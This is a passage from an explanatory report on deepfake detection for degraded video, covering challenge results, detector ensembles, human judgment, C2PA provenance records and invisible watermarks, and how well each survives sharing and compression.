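The best evidence on unfamiliar damage comes from a competition on still images. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) reports that 337 participants registered to build detectors for degraded pictures of faces. All the fakes were face swaps or reenactments, with no wholly generated scenes.

The organisers supplied 1,000 training images, with fakes from a single method and ordinary damage such as noise, blur, JPEG compression and resizing. Teams could add public datasets. The public test set added new fake methods, salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white dots), black-and-white filters and faint overlays. Teams had 24 hours and could submit once. The organisers then ran the best entries themselves on a private set with one more fake method and two more unusual kinds of damage. The table gives the AUC of the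 seven entries they ran.

| Team | Main design | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowReal | One DINOv3 model | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| INTSIG | Five models, DINOv3 and MetaCLIP2 | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| AntInternational | Two DINOv3 models | 0.923 | 0.869 |
| HCMUS-Aqua | Three streams, DINOv2 and CLIP | 0.878 | 0.852 |
| acvlab | CLIP, with routing by image quality | 0.846 | 0.801 |
| Reagvis Lab | CLIP and DINOv3 | 0.843 | 0.793 |
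| Hit Virlab | A transformer pretrained on faces | 0.842 | 0.762 |

Meta trained DINOv3, a large image model, on about 1.7 billion images. Hopf and colleagues conclude that such pretraining keeps a detector from memorising its small training set, while training on degraded images makes it robust. The lower-ranked entries suggest that pretraining isn't enough. One team left a smaller DINOv3 unchanged, trained one added layer on the 1,000 supplied images, and scored only 0.600. Another team did no training and scored 0.824 with a CLIP detector that others had already trained on a large deepfake collection.

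Most of the leading teams combined models, but the winner used one model, trained at randomly varying resolutions. INTSIG chose two families of models that were trained differently, so that their mistakes would be less alike. Two of its five models scored the image in small patches and used only the most suspicious tenth of them, so that a small forged area wouldn't disappear in an average over the whole face.

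The gains carried over only partly to unfamiliar material. The seven entries lost an average of 0.04 in AUC on the private set, with losses ranging from 0.005 to 0.08. AntInternational, which had the highest public score, lost 0.054. Its training included salt-and-pepper noise and black-and-white conversion, two of the unusual degradations in the public test, so it may have been better prepared for that test than for the private one. The new fake method could also explain the drop, because the organisers changed the degradations and the fake method at the same time.

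An AUC of 0.917 also doesn't show how many fakes the winner would catch at a 1% false-positive rate, which the challenge didn't measure. A sister competition used more than 250,000 images and wasn't limited to faces. Most of its final entries also combined several models. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) concludes that the problem is "not yet solved".

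### Combining detectors

Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes, as WaveRep, D3 and Ivy-xDetector do on RPG. Liu and colleagues suggest combining such detectors but haven't tested a combination.

The largest test of the idea here is in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026). The researchers averaged the scores of 95 detectors, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. On DF40, a standard collection of altered faces, the average detector was 61.0% accurate and the combination was 86.9% accurate. On CharadesDF, a new collection of home videos filmed on phones, the average detector was 53.7% accurate and the combination 60.7%.

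If 95 detectors were each right 53.7% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 76% of the time. The actual vote was right much less often, so the detectors must have tended to fail on the same phone videos. They were variants of 32 designs trained on the same three collections, which probably made their mistakes more alike.

Another approach, called routing, sends each file to the detector that seems best suited to it. The acvlab entry in the NTIRE challenge estimated image quality and sent clean and degraded pictures to different parts of its network. But *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a comparison by Collins, Li and Nguyen across 22 datasets, in which the apparent gains from routing vanished when whole families of data were kept out of training. A router can learn which detector does well on a familiar dataset, but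 that doesn't help with a clip from elsewhere.

### When a detector should refuse to answer

A detector can also avoid mistakes by giving no verdict on files it is likely to get wrong. Researchers call this selective prediction. Coverage is the share of files that get a verdict, and the error rate is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 clips and gives a confidence score with each verdict (the numbers are invented).

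| Clips that get a verdict | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 215 | 21.5% |
| The 700 most confident | 70% | 80 | 11.4% |
| The 400 most confident | 40% | 20 | 5.0% |

The right cut-off depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a wrong verdict. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits the basic rule to Chow, who published it in 1970. If a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal a penalty of 0.2, the detector should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 20%.

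Refused clips can go to human reviewers, who have time to check only a limited number. In the example, refusing 300 clips sends 135 of the detector's 215 mistakes, or 63%, to reviewers. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* uses the share of mistakes sent to reviewers as its main measure of a review system.

All of this depends on the detector being less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its mistakes, the error rate would stay at 21.5% no matter how many clips it refused. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) notes that few deepfake studies have checked whether this is true.

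Some detectors designed to estimate their own uncertainty do well on standard collections. In *Divide and Conquer* (2026), accuracy rose steadily as the detector refused more of its least certain cases, and refusing just 10% raised it substantially on one collection. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (2026) reports a detector whose stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points on the face-swap collection Celeb-DF, half the gap of the next-best detector.

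Ordinary detectors do much worse on poor footage. Postiglione and colleagues found that, on the phone videos, their 95 detectors averaged 0.815 confidence when they were right and 0.798 when they were wrong, so discarding low-confidence answers would remove few of the mistakes. The detectors were also overconfident when they called a video real, and degradation often makes detectors mistake fake videos for real ones.

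A separate measure of quality, such as the CRF estimate from Perelli and colleagues, could work better because it doesn't rely on the detector's own confidence. A newsroom could test the detector on clips known to be real or fake, find the estimated CRF above which mistakes become common, and refuse any verdict on video above that level. The researchers suggest reading the estimate beside the score but don't test a rule for refusing. They trained the estimator on video compressed only once, so it may misjudge a file that one service compressed heavily and another re-encoded gently.

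A detector that answers only easy cases can be almost always right, so its accuracy can make it look better than it is. In *VendorBench-100*, a comparison of 36 image detectors, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting coverage, the share of cases a detector answers, alongside accuracy.

Software must also distinguish refusals from verdicts. *Fusion Under Component Failure* describes systems that record a score of 0 when a detector crashes, which counts as a confident vote for "real". Missing answers can also push the result toward "AI". In one combination of five detectors, four returned nothing and the fifth answered "real", yet the combined probability of AI was 99.85%.

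### People compared with 95 detectors

Postiglione and colleagues also recruited 200 people online, 100 for each collection of 500 real videos and 500 fakes. The real CharadesDF videos show people doing everyday things at home, such as drinking coffee or opening a closet, often in poor light or partly turned away from the camera. The fakes are face swaps made with publicly available tools. Each person rated 60 videos, so each video received about six ratings. The five-point scale ran from "definitely authentic" to "definitely a deepfake".

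A confident mistake in the table is a score more than 0.7 away from the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | DF40, accuracy | DF40, confident mistakes | CharadesDF, accuracy | CharadesDF, confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 17.1% |
| Average detector | 61.0% | 27.9% | 53.7% | 31.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 1.9% | 92.8% | 1.0% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 0.1% | 60.7% | 0.9% |
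| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 0% | 92.4% | 0% |

On the phone videos, a group of about six ordinary people did far better than 95 detectors combined. Adding the detectors to the group raised accuracy by five points on DF40, but the small difference on CharadesDF was well within the margin of error.

Combining the people's score with the detectors' score did remove the last confident mistakes, but partly because of how averaging works. The combined score is the average of the two, so it can be off by more than 0.7 only if their errors add up to more than 1.4. Averaging pulls extreme scores towards the middle even when neither score is very informative.

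Postiglione and colleagues also stress that people and detectors never made confident mistakes on the same video. But these mistakes were so rare (8 by people and 7 by detectors on CharadesDF) that chance alone would almost always produce no overlap. The direction of these mistakes is more informative, since the people's were all fakes they took for real and the detectors' were all real videos they flagged as fake.

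Poor picture quality explains only part of the detectors' failure. Twenty measures of quality, including face size, noise and blur, accounted for 9% of the variation in detector accuracy between CharadesDF videos. The homes, faces and swapping tools in those videos were also new to the detectors. Larger faces helped people more than detectors. On DF40, people's accuracy rose from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest, while detectors' accuracy rose from 61% to 69%.

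### Why other studies find people near chance

In other studies, people did much worse. The table gives the average accuracy of individual viewers, with "uncertain" answers counted as wrong. The RA-Bench figure is balanced accuracy.

| Material | Viewers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Home phone videos with face swaps (CharadesDF) | 100 | 78% |
| Partly or wholly generated clips (FakeParts) | 80 | 75% |
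| Historical, film and nature clips | 87 | 60% |
| Wars, disasters and other major events (RA-Bench) | 20 | 66% |
| Re-encoded clips from RPG | 225 | 55% |

In the RPG survey, Liu and colleagues showed 12 fakes and 10 real clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists. The viewers were right 54.7% of the time overall, while answering "fake" every time would have scored 54.5%. They called about a third of the real clips fake. The specialists did no better than the students (52.1% against 55.0%) and caught fewer fakes.

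For RA-Bench, Liang and colleagues collected 53,550 judgments from 20 trained student reviewers. The reviewers called real clips "generated" 22.8% of the time and recognised 60.3% of the fakes. The least suspicious reviewer recognised 19% of the fakes and the most suspicious 88%. Individual reviewers accepted between 14% and 93% of the real clips as real.

Differences in the videos used probably explain most of the disagreement between studies. In a face swap of a home video, the scene is familiar and only the face looks wrong, which people are good at noticing. Many fakes in RPG and all of those in RA-Bench start from a real frame of a chaotic event, and viewers may have little idea how the event should look. RPG's clips had also been through simulated sharing, and its developers changed playback speeds and cropped borders specifically to hide clues from human viewers. The CharadesDF videos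 were of modest quality but hadn't been through a chain of reposts.

How many fakes people catch depends heavily on the generator. In RA-Bench, the same reviewers recognised 75.8% of the fakes from OmniWeaving but only 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, although both generators started from the same real frames. *FakeParts* (2025) also found that viewers spotted obvious changes of style more easily than small edits, and that clips from Google's Veo 2 were harder to spot because their motion was more convincing.

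The type of scene matters too. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), viewers often mistook nature clips for AI-generated ones. RPG used only 22 clips, so a different selection could have given a noticeably different score, however many people took part. Neither RPG nor RA-Bench tested people on the same clips before and after re-encoding, so the effect of compression on human judgment remains unclear.

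RA-Bench also gives reason to doubt that people and detectors will catch each other's mistakes. All five reviewers called 633 of its fakes real. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, caught 34% of those fakes, compared with 50% of fakes overall from the same mix of generators. The clips that fooled people were therefore also harder for the model. CharadesDF may have looked more promising because the detectors tested there mostly erred by flagging real videos as fake.

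Human review is also a poor way to screen large numbers of clips. If 1% of clips were fake, a reviewer with RA-Bench's average error rates would flag about 37 real clips for every fake. Human review makes more sense for a few important clips, when the reviewer has time to look for other evidence. Fact-checkers exposed the Evin prison and Pontianak fakes by comparing them with an older photograph and the original footage, which survey participants would not have had.

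## Whether signed provenance data survives sharing

A signed record of a file's origin seldom reaches the person checking a shared clip, because platforms usually discard it when they process an upload. Software can verify such a record however dark or grainy the footage is, so it could spare detectors and human reviewers from having to judge a clip only by what remains in its picture and sound. The main standard for these records, publicly called Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

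### How a C2PA record works

Suppose the passer-by had filmed the warehouse fire with a phone that signs its videos. Under the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the phone would build the record in five steps:

1. Compute a hash of the video file, which is a short number that depends on the file's bytes. SHA-256, the recommended method, gives a 256-bit number. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash.
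2. Write a set of statements about the file, called assertions. One contains the hash and another states that a camera created the file. Others may give the camera model or include a thumbnail.
3. Hash each assertion and list these hashes in a document called the claim.
4. Sign the claim with a secret key and attach a certificate, which identifies the product that holds the key.
5. Embed the whole record, called a manifest, in the video file. (The hash in step 1 leaves out the bytes that the manifest will occupy.)

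Anyone can then load the file into a validator, a program that repeats the calculations. If somebody has edited the picture, the file no longer matches its hash. If they also replaced the hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim. If they changed the claim to match, the signature fails, and they would need the secret key to make a new one. The validator also checks that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list, much as a browser does with a secure website.

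A valid record shows which product signed the file and that the protected parts haven't changed since, but not that the scene is genuine. If a signing camera filmed a fake playing on a monitor, the new recording would still have a valid record.

### What sharing does to the record

When WhatsApp recompresses the signed video, the bytes change, so the old hash no longer matches. C2PA designed the hash to match only the original file, not a re-encoded or shortened copy. The mismatch is the same whether the new file is a smaller video of the same fire or a video with a different building in it.

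The service that re-encodes the video can do one of three things with the record.

| What the service does | What a validator finds in the new copy |
|---|---|
| Drops the record | No record |
| Copies the old record into the new file | An invalid record, because the hash doesn't match |
| Signs a new record that cites the old one | A valid record with the earlier history attached |

To sign a new record, the service hashes the re-encoded file, adds an assertion that the old file is its parent, copies the phone's manifest into the new file and signs the new claim with its own key. A validator can check the new file against the new hash and verify the phone's signature, but it can't check the phone's hash without the original video. The fact-checker therefore has to trust the service's statement that it changed only the size and format.

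Re-signing also takes computing time. C2PA's guidance for developers describes making a manifest as "not a lightweight operation", since the software has to produce a signature and may have to contact online services. Facebook makes several versions of each upload, and each would need its own manifest. This may be one reason platforms drop the data.

The fire video went through WhatsApp, X and TikTok. The file would still carry the phone's record when it reached the fact-checker only if all three re-signed the video. If X dropped the record, TikTok could vouch only for the copy it received.

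Trimming a video can also break its provenance record. If someone cuts ten seconds from the video in an app that supports C2PA, the app can list the cut and cite the original. Other editing apps either drop the record or leave one that no longer matches. A screen recording has no earlier record to cite. An exact copy of the file, for example on a memory card, keeps a valid record.

### What platforms have done with it

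In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file contained C2PA provenance data identifying OpenAI as its source. They posted it on eight large social platforms with the default settings. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), none of the platforms kept the data or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and viewers had to click through to the description to see its "Altered or synthetic content" notice. The test used a single clip, but platforms process most uploads automatically, so other clips probably lost their data too.

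A platform can also read the record on arrival, use it to label the post, and then delete it, so a label doesn't show that the record survived. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, audited the labels that same month by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. Only 169 (33%) received a correct label. TikTok labelled content from its own AI tool but nothing from other companies' tools.

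Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. It reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026) that every platform except Instagram had improved. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, used the results to work out which data each platform reads. The table combines Indicator's results with the IPTC's analysis.

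| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | Reads C2PA data | Reads the older IPTC field |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Yes | No |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's but not Google's | Yes |
| YouTube | about 50% | Yes, at least OpenAI's | No |
| TikTok | about a third | Yes | No |
| Instagram | 14% of images | No | Yes |

The IPTC field is an unsigned metadata entry that can mark a picture as AI-generated. Meta uses it for pictures from Meta AI, while OpenAI and Google put the same information in a C2PA record. LinkedIn therefore recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta. Pinterest reads both kinds of data but missed Google's content because Google uses a more complex version of the C2PA record.

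These audits probably overstate how well labelling works for reposts, because Indicator uploaded files it had made itself. A fake downloaded from another platform might no longer contain any provenance data.

Later in 2026, platforms reported more labelling, but there was little sign that they had begun to preserve provenance records. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee and had labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total includes labels based on watermarks and creators' own declarations, so it doesn't show how often TikTok found a C2PA record. According to an IPTC (2026) guide from the same month, LinkedIn displays a "cr" pin with details from the record but removes the record from the displayed image, so users can read LinkedIn's summary but can't check the signature.

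In August, Indicator looked for detection tools from thirteen companies, found six and fooled five, but it didn't test what platforms remove. Nobody seems to have repeated the *Post*'s experiment on all eight platforms. From January 2027, a California law will require large platforms to keep provenance data where technically feasible.

### Cameras that sign, and Nikon's fault

The Leica M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to sign its pictures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Nikon, Sony and Google have since added signing to some cameras and phones. Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that works with two of its models and adds trusted time-stamps. Most of these products sign photographs, although Sony also sells a camcorder that signs video. IPTC's July 2026 list of examples includes Google's Pixel phones but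 no iPhone, so the camera probably would not have signed the passer-by's real video.

The reliability of a signature depends on the device that makes it. Nikon introduced signing on its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure function could bypass the authenticity check, as heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains. The camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image as if it were a photograph. On September 5, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) published Nikon's notice that it had suspended the service. Nikon also said it would revoke all certificates it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

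The suspension stopped photographers from installing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing images until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), online validators still accepted these images. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested an AI image that Horshack had signed with a Z6III. Nikon had revoked that camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one of Adobe's validators still showed the signature as valid. Another validator rejected it, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA makes the revocation check optional to protect users' privacy.

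Golaszewski and colleagues also found ways to change information in a file without invalidating its signature. In a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, they replaced the GPS location, which the phone had left outside the hashed part of the file. They could also replace the trusted time-stamp. For a fact-checker, a false place or date can matter as much as a false picture, because people often pass off old footage as new.

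Even if nobody changes the file, a provenance record without a trusted time-stamp stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a signed image from the Arizona Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later. C2PA lets a later user add a time-stamp to extend the record's life, but only before the certificate expires.

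Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. IPTC maintains that recent versions have fixed the problems of early ones, and cites reviews by the US standards agency NIST and by the intelligence agencies of five countries. The second review is weaker support than it sounds, because NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), a guide written with Australian, Canadian and British partners, explicitly leaves out the technical details of secure implementation. Golaszewski and colleagues examined versions up to 2.4, released in April 2026, and say that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

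Better hardware could prevent some forgeries. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an ordinary offline camera can't produce a highly trustworthy record. It recommends keeping the signing process in a secure enclave, a protected part of the device's hardware. Version 2.3 of the specification introduced certificates that indicate how secure the signing device is, so a validator could warn users about less secure devices.

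### Signed video in security cameras

A security camera normally sends its video to a recorder, and someone later exports the few minutes that matter. A single hash of the whole recording could not verify that excerpt, so manufacturers put signatures throughout the video stream.

Axis, a maker of network cameras, began an open-source project for signing video at the end of 2021 and later added signing to its own cameras. The camera stores the signatures and its public key in SEI units, which hold extra information in an H.264 or HEVC stream. Players can ignore these units and still show the picture. Axis' *Signed video* warns developers that their software must keep the units during both recording and export. The user can then verify the exported file in AXIS File Player.

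The file format can matter too. AXIS File Player supports signed H.264 and HEVC in two container formats, but only H.264 in MP4, so it couldn't verify an HEVC recording exported as an MP4, even if the footage was unaltered. Somebody also has to turn signing on before the event, according to the manual for Axis body-worn cameras. Nobody can add the camera's signature to old footage.

ONVIF, an industry group that sets common standards for security cameras, has developed a similar method that works across manufacturers. It links the signing information to each frame and to the camera. According to ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*, users can copy or export part of a recording and still verify it, under certain conditions. ONVIF's *Media Signing* specification also explains how to export files without losing the signatures. The signatures don't cover sound, so they can't show whether somebody has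 altered a recorded conversation.

A signature can survive export if the recorder copies the compressed video unchanged and keeps the extra data. If the recorder recompresses the video to save space, or the owner blurs a bystander's face, the signed frames change and verification fails. Uploading the export to X would have the same effect.

Suppose the camera across the road had signed its footage of the warehouse fire. The fact-checker could ask the owner for an export and verify that nobody had altered the video since it left the camera. This would help even if the fire covered only a few blurry pixels. But if a police officer filmed a monitor playing the footage, as somebody did with the security footage of Borhan Street in Tehran, the new recording would not contain the original camera's signature.

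Signed exports could also help in court. In *Matter of M.S.*, nobody who had made or stored the home security clips testified. A valid camera signature could have shown that the clips came unaltered from a particular camera, but not how the FBI's suspect got them. ONVIF's *ExportFileFormat* describes how to sign an exported file repeatedly, presumably so that each person who handles the file can add a signature.

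### What a missing record shows

A missing provenance record is very weak evidence of whether a shared clip is real. The camera may not sign its videos, the generator may not have added a record, a platform may have dropped the record, or a forger may have removed it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can remove or break the data. For this reason, OpenAI's public verification tool, which covers images and audio, gives no definite answer when it finds no signal.

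Some Sora videos may never have had C2PA provenance data, although OpenAI said it added the data to all of them. One user who checked Sora 2 downloads found it only in videos without the visible Sora watermark, which only subscribers to the $200-a-month plan could download. *The Washington Post* also reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the watermark nor the data.

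Simple arithmetic shows when a missing record would be useful evidence. Let $r$ be the share of real clips that start with a record, $f$ the share of fakes that do, and $k$ the share of records that survive sharing. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{no record}\mid\text{fake})}{P(\text{no record}\mid\text{real})}=\frac{1-fk}{1-rk}$$

If this ratio is 1, a missing record is no evidence either way. The table's numbers are all invented, including the assumption that half of all clips are fake.

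| Real clips signed | Fakes signed | Records that survive | Fakes among clips without a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | 36% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 51% |
| 90% | 50% | 100% | 83% |

In the second row, a clip without a record is more likely to be real, because half the fakes carry records that identify them as fake. A missing record is strong evidence of a fake only in the last row, where nearly all cameras sign their footage and platforms preserve all records. Forgers can also strip their records on purpose. If they all did, the share of fakes among clips without a record in the second row would rise from 36% to 53%.

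*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) makes the same point about incentives. To discourage forgers from removing provenance data, a platform would have to treat its absence as suspicious, so real content would need to carry it too. IPTC hopes that missing data will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. But the NSA warns in its guide that "Lack of provenance information should not automatically make media less trustworthy", partly because people may leave it out to protect their privacy. Treating missing data as suspicious too soon would do most harm to witnesses with older phones, whose real footage would become easier to dismiss as fake.

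### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the C2PA standard argue that critics often expect it to detect synthetic media. In a response to common criticisms, C2PA (2025) calls the standard "not a cure-all for misinformation" and describes it as a complement to fact-checking and detection. IPTC says C2PA data is designed to be removable, because many programs have legitimate reasons to remove metadata and forcing them to keep it could reduce users' control over their files.

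IPTC recommends that news publishers remove all existing C2PA data and sign the finished file themselves until tools for deleting sensitive details become more common. This protects sources who might be in danger if a record revealed their location. The public can then trace the file to the publisher but not to the camera, so they have to trust the newsroom's own checks.

Signing is most useful when the checker can get an official or original file. France Télévisions, for example, signs its daily news broadcasts. According to the NSA's guide, consistently signing a person's recordings makes it harder for others to pass off a fake as genuine. A fact-checker could compare a suspicious clip with the signed original on the broadcaster's own site, even if every copy on social media had lost its provenance data.

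The same approach could work for the warehouse fire. If the passer-by had filmed it with a signing phone and kept the original, the fact-checker could ask for that file and verify it, whatever WhatsApp, X and TikTok had done to the copies. If nobody could find the passer-by, the fact-checker could try C2PA's soft binding, which uses a watermark or content fingerprint to look up a stored copy of the provenance record. This works only if somebody stored the record in advance and the watermark or fingerprint survives the same re-encoding.

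## Whether invisible watermarks survive, and when they mislead

An invisible watermark can survive a re-encoding that destroys a C2PA record, because it is part of the picture or sound itself. Its designers can also choose a signal that compression tends to keep, which isn't possible with the accidental traces that detectors use.

### How a learned watermark works

Most recent watermarks use two neural networks trained together, an encoder that adds a faint signal and a decoder that tests for it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe this approach for SynthID, which Google announced in August 2023 and now adds to all its AI-generated images. Training repeats four steps:

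1. The encoder slightly changes a picture.
2. The training software compresses, resizes or otherwise alters the marked picture, and does the same to an unmarked one.
3. The decoder judges whether each picture has the mark.
4. The software adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, while keeping the encoder's changes too small to see.

In symbols, with $f$ for the encoder, $g$ for the decoder and $\tau$ for a random alteration, the goal is

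$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, $d$ measures the visible change to picture $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. After training, the developers set a threshold that gives the false-positive rate they want.

The watermark survives partly because the encoder spreads it over many pixels. Suppose the encoder raises or lowers each pixel by half a brightness level in a fixed, random-looking pattern, and compression weakens this to 0.1 levels (the numbers are invented). If the picture itself varies by about 20 levels, the watermark can't be detected from any single pixel. But the decoder knows the pattern, so it can reverse the sign wherever the encoder lowered a pixel and then average all the pixels. Over the 921,600 pixels of a 720p frame,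 random variation in the average shrinks to $20/\sqrt{921{,}600}\approx 0.02$ levels. This puts the watermark 4.8 standard deviations above zero, which would happen by chance in less than one in a million unmarked frames. In a 480p copy, which has fewer than half the pixels, the figure would be only 3.2. Learned decoders are more complicated but benefit from the same averaging.

Spreading the signal wouldn't help if it consisted of very fine detail, because an ordinary codec would round it away everywhere. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *COVER*, therefore penalised their watermark during training for using high frequencies. On average over 12 codec settings, 93.7% of its bits were read correctly, and at the worst setting 73.7% were. Without the penalty, these figures fell to 91.2% and 68.7%. Leaving simulated rounding out of the training did more harm, lowering them to 89.1% and 65.3%.

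### Strength, message length and false alarms

A watermark usually carries a message, called the payload, such as an identifier for the generator or for a stored record. Researchers measure how much of it survives by bit accuracy, the share of bits the decoder reads correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

A checker who knows which message to expect doesn't need every bit. If an unmarked file produces random bits, the chance that at least $k$ of $n$ match the expected message is

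$$P=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}2^{-n}$$

With a 256-bit message, requiring 167 bits to match keeps the chance of flagging an unmarked file below one in a million, so the watermark can lose a third of its message and still be identified reliably. An 8-bit message will match perfectly by chance in one unmarked file in 256. Cao and colleagues' watermark has only 8 bits, and when they required all of them to match, they identified 71% of marked videos. The rival watermark VideoShield, which has a longer message, was identified in 97% despite a slightly lower bit accuracy.

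Longer messages are also harder to recover, because each bit gets a smaller share of the signal. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested a 1,024-bit watermark, ChunkySeal, on video compressed with H.264 at CRF 23. Its bit accuracy was 89% on average but only 65% on the worst clip. *DINVMark* (2025) also reports that accuracy falls significantly when long messages are combined with strong compression.

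Developers can make a watermark stronger, but viewers may then see it. The next table gives Kazempourradi and colleagues' results for two 256-bit watermarks after the same compression. VMAF measures how good a video looks compared with the original, with a maximum score of 100.

| Watermark and strength | Bit accuracy | Bit accuracy, worst clip | Clips with every bit correct | VMAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
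| PixelSeal, 0.2 (default) | 98.4% | 94.9% | 4 of 6 | 95.5 |
| PixelSeal, 0.4 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 5 of 6 | 86.0 |
| Video Seal, 0.2 (default) | 98.6% | 92.2% | 4 of 6 | 94.0 |
| Video Seal, 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 6 of 6 | 82.1 |
| Video Seal, 0.7 | 99.7% | 99.2% | 3 of 6 | 66.6 |
| Video Seal, 1.1 | 95.4% | 90.2% | 0 of 6 | 54.6 |

Beyond a certain point, strengthening the watermark makes it more visible and less reliable. Kazempourradi and colleagues explain that the codec damages strong signals too, and that Video Seal's decoder was not trained at the highest strength. Six 2.5-second clips are too few for a precise comparison, but all six passed the 167-bit test at every strength.

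False alarms depend on how the detector decides that a watermark is present, as well as on the watermark itself. TrustMark, an image watermark from Adobe, corrects reading errors by looking for the nearest valid message. Because random bits are sometimes close to a valid message, its four versions reported a watermark in 6% to 15% of unmarked images. Kazempourradi and colleagues got no false matches when they compared the same readings with one expected message, but they tested only 85 images, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of up to 4.2%. Showing by testing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,688 different images with no false matches.

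### Video after compression, resizing and filming

Cao and colleagues compressed 500 generated clips, each with 16 frames of 256 × 256 pixels. The table gives the bit accuracy of four watermarks.

| Watermark | H.264, CRF 23 | H.264, CRF 35 | H.264, CRF 45 | HEVC, CRF 26 | HEVC, CRF 40 | HEVC, CRF 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVER | 99.7% | 98.0% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 96.4% | 73.7% |
| VideoShield | 99.8% | 96.8% | 75.9% | 99.4% | 91.6% | 68.9% |
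| Video Seal | 94.2% | 62.1% | 50.5% | 86.4% | 55.2% | 50.2% |
| VideoSignature | 59.3% | 49.7% | 44.1% | 57.4% | 46.8% | 45.9% |

The first column is closest to an ordinary upload, since none of RPG's platform profiles goes above CRF 24. Three of the four watermarks do well there, while VideoSignature is already close to chance. Video Seal did better on the 1080p clips in the previous table, perhaps because a larger frame gives it more pixels per bit. If so, WhatsApp's reduction of the warehouse fire video to 480p could damage the watermark more than compression does.

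*SKeDA* (2026), a watermark for text-to-video generators, had a bit accuracy of 96.9% after H.264 compression at CRF 30 and 95% after HEVC compression at the same setting. At CRF 40, which shrank files to about 1% of their original size, its bit accuracy was still about 80%.

A watermark can survive resizing and frame-rate changes, but designing it to resist one kind of damage can make it weaker against another. In *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026), a watermark survived H.264 compression at CRF 28, a 50% reduction in size (enlarged again before reading) and conversion from 30 to 24 frames per second, with nearly every bit correct on all three test clips. At CRF 32, only one of the three clips could still be verified, and the watermark did not survive cropping. A variant tied to fixed positions in the frame survived cropping to 90% on all three clips, but its readings were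 close to chance after the frame-rate conversion.

In the broadest video test, Kazempourradi and colleagues put 120 clips marked with Video Seal through 24 kinds of processing, including H.264 at CRF 35, conversion to 15 frames per second, rotation, cropping and a simulated screen recording. The expected message was still recognisable in 92% of the resulting clips. The watermark failed when a clip was shrunk and placed inside another video, as might happen when a commentator shows a clip in the corner of the screen.

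Neither team put marked video through a repost chain like RPG's or filmed a real screen. Kazempourradi and colleagues did simulate recapture of still images with a tilted view, blur, sensor noise and JPEG compression, and TrustMark often survived. Their simulation left out moiré, so it may be easier to survive than real recapture.

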